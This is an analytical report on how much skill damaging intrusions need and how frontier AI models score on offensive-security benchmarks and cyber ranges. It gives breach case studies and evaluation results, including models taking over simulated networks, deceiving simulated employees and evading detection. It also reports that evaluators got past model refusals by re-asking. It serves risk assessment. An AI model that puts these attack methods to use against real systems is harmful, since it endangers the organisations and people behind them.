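The records don't show what share of successful breaches began with a zero-day. Google's count of nine zero-days used by criminals is small beside the hundreds of flaws attacked each year, but it doesn't establish that share because one zero-day can produce many victims. The CL0P campaign against Oracle's customers, for instance, relied on only one or two. Known flaws probably start most exploit-based intrusions by ordinary ransomware groups, while zero-days matter more in espionage and a few mass data thefts.

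Skilled attackers use known flaws too, so the use of one does not imply low skill. Mandiant points out that organisations are slow to patch firewalls, VPN devices and similar equipment, and often leave them out of their patching programmes, so attackers can keep exploiting old flaws in them. A capable group has no reason to use a zero-day where an old exploit still works. UNC5221, a Chinese espionage group, exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months in 2025, and it also used known flaws. Charrier and colleagues think that Chinese espionage groups have become better at passing exploits to one another, because more of them now attack a new flaw soon after its disclosure.

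### Weak settings

Some attackers don't need a software flaw because an unsafe setting lets them in. Verizon's data on how long these settings last comes from a company that monitors the cloud accounts of suppliers and other business partners. The row on KEV flaws, included for comparison, comes from Verizon's patching data.

| Problem | Fully fixed | Time until half were fixed | Still open in the long run |
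|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or badly configured second login factor | by 23% of organisations | about a month | 32% |
| Weak passwords and excess permissions | by 31% of organisations | almost eight months | nearly half |
| KEV flaws | 26% of flaws | one to four weeks | 9% |

The settings last longer than the flaws, even though changing a password is easier than patching a server. Part of the reason is that nobody publishes a catalog of one company's bad settings with a deadline for each entry. The category also combines weak passwords with excess permissions. A weak password is easy to recognise and may let an attacker straight in. An excess permission lets an account do more than its owner needs, which helps only an attacker who has already taken over the account. Verizon considers it almost impossible for a busy administrator to judge every permission in a large cloud service. The slow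 repair of permissions may therefore be hiding faster repair of passwords. The sample behind that row is also small, at 354 compared with 7,513 for second login factors.

A missing second factor matters most when criminals can buy stolen passwords, because a bought password is then enough to log in. In another set of cloud data, Verizon found that 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without a second factor on a service that rents out computing infrastructure. On Snowflake, a cloud database service, the figure was only 14%. Attackers had used stolen logins to take data from many Snowflake customers in 2024, and Verizon thinks this prompted most of the others to add a second factor. If so, organisations can fix this problem fairly quickly after seeing others suffer from it.

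Weak settings support premise 1 better than unpatched flaws do. An attacker who has the password to an account with no second factor can log in without using an exploit or understanding the software behind the login page. But these data cover opportunities for intrusion rather than actual intrusions. They also come mainly from cloud services, where Mandiant found that attackers most often got in through voice phishing.

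### Known flaws that still take skill

An attacker who cannot build an exploit for a known flaw has to find one, but many of the exploits shared on sites such as GitHub are useless. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers review thousands of them and most often reject one because it contains no exploit code. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for flaws in the news, and a beginner may lose days on fakes that a specialist would recognize.

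VulnCheck catalogued more than 20,000 public exploits and technical analyses in 2025, and had reviewed another 17,800 by mid-August 2026. An attacker with mid-level skill, who can tell good code from bad and adapt it to a slightly different target, therefore has plenty of real material to choose from.

When no exploit exists, the work of writing one depends heavily on the type of flaw. In an injection flaw, a program runs part of a visitor's input as a command. An attacker who understands the flaw can often exploit it with a single well-chosen request, which works the same way every time.

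Memory-safety errors are much harder to exploit. In these errors, a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, for example by using a block after releasing it. The immediate result is usually a crash. To gain control, the attacker has to arrange the contents of memory so that the faulty operation changes exactly the right data, and get past the operating system's defences against this. An exploit that works on one version may crash the next. Leading AI models can do some of this work, as Anthropic's test on the core of Windows showed, but a person would need well above mid-level skill to do it.

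About 35% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count were memory-safety errors, according to Charrier and colleagues. The KEV catalog consists of flaws that attackers have exploited, so many of its entries are presumably memory-safety errors too. Without a public exploit, an attacker needs nearly as much skill to exploit one of these known flaws as to exploit a zero-day.

Flaws that are hard to exploit are concentrated in certain kinds of software. Charrier and colleagues found errors such as the reuse of freed memory mainly in browsers and the cores of operating systems. Injection flaws were common in the web-facing equipment and business software through which attackers often enter a company. Google calls even the zero-days among them "rudimentary avenues for initial access." Content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's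 list for the first half of 2026. According to Pogorelec, 34 of the 43 flaws that Rapid7 tracked required neither a login nor any action by a user.

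## How much skill the most damaging intrusions took

Statistics on how intrusions begin count a break-in at a dental practice and a break-in at a national payment system as one incident each, so they cannot show which intrusions do the most harm. Suppose 95 of a country's 100 intrusions in a year are simple and cost $0.2 million each, while the other five are advanced and cost $10 million each. The simple intrusions would make up 95% of the incidents but only 28% of the losses ($19 million of $69 million).

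Premise 4 could still be true in that country, since $19 million is substantial harm even though the advanced attacks cost more. But it would take 50 extra simple intrusions to do as much damage as one extra advanced one. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, lists as an open question how to compare AI help spread over many novices with AI help that lets a single attacker carry out a very large attack.

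The example also assumes that simple intrusions always stay cheap. Four well-documented cases show that they sometimes don't.

### Four attacks with a simple way in

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 29 April 2021 an attacker logged in to its VPN with an employee's username and password, through an old profile that did not ask for a one-time passcode. This account comes from *Prepared Statement* (Carmakal, 2021), testimony to Congress by the chief technology officer of Mandiant, which investigated the attack. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the password was complicated (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022), so it would have been hard to guess. But the same password was in use on another website, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial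 Pipeline password was reused*.

The attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, and on 7 May Colonial discovered that ransomware had encrypted its business systems. The testimony contains little about how they got from the VPN to those systems. The attackers were partners of DarkSide, a profit-sharing ransomware service. Carmakal says that the groups behind DarkSide attacks varied in technical sophistication and that some had also worked for other ransomware services. We therefore can't tell how skilled this group was from its link to DarkSide, although its members may well have had practice.

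Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. The US government later recovered 63.7 of them, by then worth only $2.3 million, according to Utility Dive. The fuel shortage did far more harm than the ransom, and it followed from Colonial's decision to disconnect the systems that run the pipeline so that the attackers could not reach them. Drivers on the East Coast bought fuel in a panic, and many service stations ran out. The attackers disrupted a large part of the country without showing that they could operate a pipeline or even reach its controls.

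The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 also began with a password. Change, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American clinics, pharmacies and insurers. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, somebody posted the login of a low-level customer support employee in a Telegram group known for selling stolen credentials. The next day, criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that had no second login factor, as UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

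The attackers needed nine days to encrypt the company's systems because the support employee's account they started with didn't have enough access. They used privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than an account was given, to reach the server that manages everyone's accounts. They copied patients' data between 17 and 20 February. On 21 February they encrypted both the Windows machines and the systems running ESXi, software that lets one physical computer host many virtual servers. These details come from UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*.

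Witty said that during those nine days the attackers moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways" but did not explain how. The state of Nebraska, which is suing the company, describes a network that was easy to move through. It alleges that Change stored passwords in readable text, reused them across different parts of the network, gave users access they did not need and did too little to block privilege escalation. In its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the District Court of Lancaster County, Nebraska, accepted these allegations only to decide whether the case could continue, so they are not findings.

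Each side has a reason to prefer its own version, since a company looks less negligent if its attacker was brilliant, and a state suing for negligence needs to show that the defences were bad. Neither version mentions a newly discovered flaw, but both describe someone more capable than a beginner. The attacker created administrator accounts, installed backdoors in case the company noticed, and went undetected for nine days. If Nebraska's description is right, mid-level skill would probably have been enough.

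The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, almost twice the $1.6 billion it first expected, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). That figure leaves out what clinics and pharmacies lost when their payments stopped. By mid-May 2024, UnitedHealth had advanced about $7 billion to healthcare providers, mostly as loans, to keep them going. Those advances give an idea of how much money normally passed through the systems the attackers had stopped.

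Attackers got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by deceiving someone. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, said in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that an attacker posed as a particular person on 17 April 2025 and had that person's details ready. The entry also involved a third party. Norman called it "sophisticated impersonation" and distinguished it from just asking for a new password. He had an obvious interest in making the attack sound sophisticated, but the attacker did have to collect accurate personal details and use them convincingly, which takes preparation and nerve more than technical knowledge.

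M&S noticed the intruders two days later. It believes whoever started the attack was working with DragonForce, a separate ransomware operation, so no one involved would have needed every skill. M&S's mix of old and new systems also made it easier for the intruders to move between them. The company then switched off many systems itself, and more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. M&S lost roughly £10 million of profit a week while its website could not take orders.

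In July 2025, Norman estimated that the attack would reduce profit by £300 million before insurance. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026), published the following May, shows that adjusted profit fell by about £210 million after a £100 million insurance payment. Without that payment, it would have fallen by about £310 million, close to Norman's estimate. The company separately recorded another £131.3 million in costs from the attack. Some of the fall in profit may have had other causes, such as higher taxes, but the attack's total cost before insurance could plausibly exceed £400 million.

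The thefts from customers of Snowflake, the cloud database service, come closest to being simple from beginning to end. Between February and October 2024, a small group logged in to the accounts of at least 165 organisations. The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026) reports that infostealer malware had collected the passwords, in some cases as early as November 2020, and that nobody had changed them since. The accounts had no second login factor and accepted connections from any network. Mandiant concluded that the campaign was "not the result of any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure".

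The attackers could skip most of the work that the Change intruders had to do. A Snowflake account gives direct access to the data, so they did not need to spread through a network, take over an account server or encrypt anything. They copied what they found and threatened to publish it.

Even so, the people who did this were not beginners. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, describes Connor Riley Moucka, who pleaded guilty in August 2026, as a software engineer with links to breaches and voice phishing since at least 2020. Another member, the former US soldier Cameron John Wagenius, helped develop SSH Brute, a tool the group used to obtain logins, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (2026). Mandiant traced every Snowflake case it handled to infostealers, so these thefts apparently did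 not depend on Wagenius's tool. The group had more skill than the campaign seems to have needed, so we can't tell from its success how a novice would have done.

The financial losses were small for such a famous case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026) reports more than $2.5 million in ransoms and more than $9.5 million in losses to the victim companies, an average of about $58,000 per organisation. Colonial paid a larger ransom than all the Snowflake victims combined, presumably because a company that cannot operate is under more pressure than one that fears embarrassment. But the $9.5 million excludes any harm to the victims' own customers. The stolen records covered at least 100 million people and included the call and text history of nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers over six months in 2022.

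### Three attacks through trusted software

NotPetya, SolarWinds and MOVEit are the usual examples of damaging intrusions that took skill. In each, the attackers reached their victims through software the victims had good reason to trust.

NotPetya was a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. Its operators took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used, and sent the malware out as an update. It then spread by itself between Windows machines and made them unusable, including at multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the catastrophes that AI developers can study to work out worst-case scenarios. John Halstead put its damage at $10 billion.

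NotPetya shows that an attack can need a great deal of skill without needing a new flaw. Much of it would fit the definition of a low-sophistication intrusion. To spread, the malware used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that somebody had leaked online two months earlier. Microsoft had already released a fix. The malware also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which was a familiar technique. But it took a capable team to deliver the malware through an accounting program's updates and to make it spread so quickly without anyone directing it.

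The SolarWinds attackers, from Russia's foreign intelligence service, needed even more patience. They secretly altered SolarWinds' build process for Orion, its network management program, so that the company itself signed and distributed a backdoor. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the attackers followed up on only a small fraction of them. Mandiant identified the attack in December 2020, according to its technology chief (Carmakal (2024), in *Carmakal Written Statement*). The purpose was espionage, and nobody can reliably put a price on a government's stolen emails, so ranking attacks by financial loss leaves out much of what the most skilled attackers do.

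In the MOVEit thefts of 2023, nearly all the skill went into getting in. The attackers, who used the CL0P extortion brand that later appeared in the Oracle campaign, had a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange files. The zero-day was an injection flaw, so once the attackers had a working exploit, they could reuse it on one server after another. They stole data from more than 2,000 organisations without needing to spread through anyone's network. In the Change Healthcare attack, by contrast, getting in was easy and the work afterwards was harder.

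### Which attacks cost the most

The table ranks the seven attacks by their quantified losses. The skill ratings are judgements based on what is publicly known about each case.

| Attack | Skill needed to get in | Skill needed afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | High | High | About $10 billion |
| Change Healthcare | Low | Medium, possibly higher | $3.1 billion in 2024 |
| Marks & Spencer | Medium, mostly social | Probably medium | About £300 million in profit, plus £131 million in costs |
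| Snowflake customers | Low | Low | More than $9.5 million |
| Colonial Pipeline | Low | Unclear | $4.4 million ransom, about half recovered; fuel shortage not included |
| MOVEit | High | Low | Spread over thousands of victims |
| SolarWinds | High | High | Mostly espionage |

NotPetya did more financial damage than the four attacks that got in by simple means, which together cost less than $4 billion. This resembles the invented example, in which a few advanced attacks do more damage than many simple ones. But the attack on Change weakens the comparison, because it began with a support employee's password and still cost several times the hundreds of millions of dollars that Halstead considered usual for other very large attacks.

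The losses seem to depend more on the victim's position in its industry than on the attacker's skill. Change handles about half of all medical claims in the United States, according to Nebraska's complaint, and Colonial carries nearly as large a share of East Coast fuel. The same nine days of work against a regional clinic would have cost a tiny fraction of $3.1 billion. Emergency shutdowns by Change, Colonial and M&S also added to the damage. All three companies defended shutting down, and they may well have been right, since staying online could have been worse.

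This gives the reply its best argument on premise 4. If AI lets criminals of modest ability attack many more networks, some of those networks will belong to companies that a whole industry depends on, whether or not the attackers know it in advance. The argument is weaker if such companies' networks are usually harder to move through once an attacker is inside. The FortiGate attacker, who had AI help throughout, gave up on most targets that put up any resistance. But according to Nebraska, Change was both vital and badly defended.

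Loss data on ordinary incidents suggest that total losses depend heavily on rare disasters. Change's costs for 2024 equal about 22,000 ransoms of $139,875, the median in Verizon's 2026 data. This comparison overstates the gap, because a ransom is only one part of what a victim loses and often not the largest. But the other costs would have to make the typical loss a thousand times the median ransom to bring it near Change's.

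M&S had already come to a similar view of its own risks. Its general counsel, Nick Folland, told MPs that the company had been "insuring for the trivia and not for the catastrophic". A year before the attack, it changed its insurance so that it would bear the first losses itself and the insurers would pay in the worst case.

Ransom figures can't show whether losses depend on how the attackers got in. Testing that would take a representative set of incidents, with the entry method and full cost recorded for each. If intrusions that begin with stolen passwords cost as much on average as those that begin with zero-days, premise 4 would be well supported. If they cost a hundredth as much, the reply would hold only if AI added an enormous number of attacks. Seven famous cases can't show which is true, because they are remembered for their size and so aren't representative.

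### Selection and hindsight

A second invented example shows the problem with studying only famous cases. Suppose criminals log in to 10,000 companies with stolen passwords and cause a disaster at ten of them. At the rest, they find little of value or somebody stops them. Investigators who study only the disasters will find a stolen password in every one and may conclude that stolen passwords lead to disaster, although in this example the chance is one in a thousand. To calculate that chance, they would need to know about the other 9,990 intrusions, which don't lead to public hearings or testimony.

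Witty said that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. Most of these were probably automated probes that posed little danger, so the figure is a poor guide to a determined attacker's odds. But crude attempts against a large company are evidently very common, and very few end like the attack on Change.

Public accounts of these cases also make the entry look more important than the rest of the intrusion. A missing second login factor is easy to explain to a legislator. Senator Rob Portman said at the Colonial hearing that the lack of one "easily allowed the hackers to gain access", which fairly described the login. The hearing covered the eight days that followed in much less detail. In the Change case, too, the public knows the name of the portal and the date of the login but not how the attackers gained control of the account server.

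Hindsight also makes the missing control look more obvious than it was. UnitedHealth's policy already required a second factor on systems that outsiders could reach, but it had bought Change in late 2022 and staff were still bringing the server there up to standard. The attacker got into M&S despite its second factor and password controls. Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on the retailer's systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. Investigators can usually name a basic measure that would have stopped the attack, but they can't say as easily what the attacker would have tried next.

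Getting in was still simple. A person with very little skill could have logged in to Colonial, Change or the Snowflake accounts with the right password. Without help, though, that person would probably have got no further at Change than a support employee's desktop, with no way to reach the account server and nothing to encrypt. The Snowflake thefts were different because logging in was most of the attack.

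## Which common attack methods AI benchmarks test, and how models score

Premise 2 is that AI models have the skills simple intrusions need. Benchmarks now provide good evidence that models can exploit known flaws and spread through a badly defended network, but very little evidence either way about attacks that use stolen passwords or deception.

Verizon's breach data give a rough measure of this gap. About 31% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw, 16% with phishing, 6% with pretexting and 13% with credential abuse. Exploit benchmarks therefore give direct evidence about how fewer than a third of breaches begin. The other three methods, which benchmarks hardly test, together start 35%. The remaining 34% began in ways that Verizon's list doesn't name.

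The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found the same methods at large organisations, where 88% of incidents began with an exploited public-facing application, an exploited remote service, phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

The calculation covers only the first step of a breach. Tests of what an attacker does after getting in are relevant to many more breaches, since most in Verizon's data are multi-stage attacks.

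### Puzzles and known flaws

Cybench consists of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves. The best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments. Most of the rise came in the second half of 2025. OpenAI saw a similar jump on its own CTFs, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Epoch AI considers that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench, scoring so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish the best models.

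The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need, which makes its results easier to translate into a level of skill than a percentage on Cybench. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed about half. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

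AISI also measures a model's skill by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. It timed experts on some tasks and estimated the time for the rest. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert more than eight hours, so the tasks are now too short to measure the leading models.

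CVE-Bench is closer to an ordinary break-in. It contains 40 web applications with known flaws, and a model succeeds on one if it achieves any of eight harmful results, such as reading files or gaining higher privileges. OpenAI ran 34 of them in a harder form, without describing the flaw to the model or showing it the source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired the test, along with its own CTFs, because models had saturated both.

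CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws, but a model has less to do on each. The model reads a description of the flaw and writes an input that crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did this for 74% of the flaws, and Epoch AI suspects that newer models have essentially saturated the test. A crash is only the start of most attacks, so a high score on CyberGym overstates what a model could do to a victim.

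ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It has 41 tasks, and the score depends on how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI thinks the model's recall of training data may have inflated this result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled from training.

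Memory of known flaws explains only part of Astra's success. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra still ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

ExploitBench scores are not directly comparable with scores on ExploitGym, a similar test with 898 flaws, because ExploitBench leaves standard protections on and ExploitGym switches them off. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited to run code, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

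Of these tests, CVE-Bench best matches the first step of a typical company breach, because attackers often enter through web-facing software. ExploitBench tests attacks on a heavily protected browser component, which take well above mid-level skill. A model that scores zero on running code in that component might still be able to exploit an injection flaw in a company's web server.

### Spreading through a network

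Cyber ranges test what attackers do after they get into a network, the stage that password sellers and access brokers leave to their customers. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

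Newer models got further with the same amount of computation. GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps (69%), which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never completed more than three.

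Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. For Opus 4.6, a 59% gain would mean going from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later published for the larger limit. Raising the limit requires no skill from the person running the model, and a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

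Spending more on tokens brings an attacker diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps, about six in this example. On that trend, a billion-token run would cost around $850 and reach only about step 21.

In April 2026, a better model, Mythos Preview, became the first to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. By then, AISI had raised its estimate of how long a human expert would need for The Last Ones from 14 hours to about 20.

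In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also completed The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that the model did so once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, had averaged step 11.

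AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-secured network in which AISI had planted no attack route. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

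Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which is far more than a simple intrusion requires.

### Passwords and deception

None of the tests above measures entry by stolen password, partly because it takes so little skill. Even trying a list of common passwords requires only a simple script. Ranges do cover the use of passwords inside a network. In Zero Energy, for instance, the models had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

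The gap matters because attackers already use AI for this kind of entry. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools to look for exposed systems and rapidly try weak passwords, without exploiting new flaws or known but unpatched ones. A model's score on CVE-Bench or ExploitBench would have been a poor guide to its usefulness in those attacks.

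Deception is harder to test because it needs somebody to deceive. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* partly gets around this with simulated employees, who vary in how careful they are about security and respond to attempts to manipulate them. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents, and in some of them the model has to pick out login details from recordings of simulated meetings. Monitoring tools also react to what the attacker does.

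At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this benchmark, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 16.6% and Mythos 5 had scored 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios.

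These results are impressive for whole attacks but weak evidence of how well models deceive people. Irregular keeps the scenarios private and publishes an average across them, so a model could score well mainly through technical skill. The employees are also simulated by programs, so their behaviour alone doesn't show how often a real person would give up a password.

### When models reached mid-level skill

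The dates in the table depend on the threshold chosen. For puzzles and known flaws, a model must solve most of Cybench or CyberGym, or match a model that did. For spreading through a network, it must complete The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts.

| Attack method | What counts as success | Latest score | Generally available model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | CVE-Bench: a harmful result in a web application. CyberGym: a crash in the unpatched version only | Both at or near saturation | By February 2026 | Probably June 2026 |
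| Isolated puzzles | Cybench: recovering a hidden string | Saturated; 82% in November 2025 | Late 2025 | About April 2026 |
| Spreading through a network | The Last Ones: takeover of a weakly defended network. Zero Energy: control of a hardened one | 7 of 10 attempts; every completed run | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Credential abuse as a way in | No separate test | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Phishing and pretexting | CyScenarioBench: completing a whole attack, which may include deception | 59% for whole attacks | Unknown | Unknown |

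Two of the open-weight dates are based on AISI's comparisons. On AISI's graded tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, in November 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Some of these tasks involve finding and exploiting flaws, but they differ from CyberGym's, so the June date is less certain than the others.

The dates for generally available models may be earlier than when an ordinary criminal could get the same performance. AISI usually switches off the safeguards on American closed models to measure what they can do, but paying customers get them with safeguards on. The open-weight dates don't have this problem. Kimi K3 comes with safeguards, but UK AISI and CAISI found that they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals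 by asking again.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was weak on this range, doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC uses a similar figure to predict that open models will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills during 2027. That date could be too early or too late, because AISI measured the lag against models released before the large jumps of April 2026. Kimi K3's results suggest that open models take longer to catch up on the hardest work. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models at the time did so on an average of 20.

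The lag matters less for simple intrusions, because by July 2026 at least one open model could take over a weakly defended network.

### The missing defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A real attacker who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes. AISI also built a route into the range, so there is always something for a model to find if it keeps searching.

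Leading models appear to have improved much less at avoiding detection than at hacking. Irregular tests models on 22 short technical tasks, which fall into three groups. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score comes from only a handful of tasks, but the contrast with the other two groups is large.

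Zero Energy partly fills the gap. Its machines ran endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks malicious activity, and administrators had to work from a dedicated computer. The models got past both defenses. However, no human or AI team was responding to alerts, and one Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about spreading through a secured network but poor evidence about getting into one.

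The absence of defenders matters less if an attack would finish before anyone noticed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a company with staff watching its alerts around the clock time to notice something and cut the attacker off. But Marks & Spencer took two days to notice its intruders, and Change Healthcare's went undetected for nine days. A 15-hour attack would have ended well before either company reacted. Many small firms have nobody watching, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

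Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the newest models may well be able to break into some British organisations unaided, judging by the standard of security the NCSC usually finds. He does not regard Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

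Real networks also differ from the ranges in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage their accounts. It has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a working company. Those systems give an attacker more weaknesses to choose from, but they could also waste a model's time on dead ends.

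The tests also give the model its target and goal, whereas a criminal has to decide which company to attack, what data is worth stealing and whether the victim is likely to pay. Benchmark scores therefore can't show whether AI would help someone choose the next Change Healthcare. This limitation matters much more for a group that wants one very large ransom than for criminals who attack any system they find open.

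### Tests on real products

Specialists who call the usual benchmarks too easy have increasingly turned to real software. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "useless".

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that uses real phones, databases, web services and other products, and keeps as many of their normal defences as the set-up allows. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints. The model gets a starting point and an objective, such as reading a protected file, and can use any route it finds. Irregular hides a value that the model can obtain only by achieving the objective, which makes success easy to verify.

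GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently unreliable. Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty before any model tries it, because nobody knows in advance which route, if any, will work. The total measures progress better than any single row.

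OpenAI and Irregular disagree about how far these abilities extend. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, which covers models that can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Irregular found several zero-days in Astra's work, including one in a widely used database that would let an attacker run commands on the server, but concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The companies may disagree partly because they tested different things. OpenAI relied partly on its own experts' work against hardened browsers and operating systems, while in one of Irregular's browser challenges the model succeeded only with an important layer of protection switched off.

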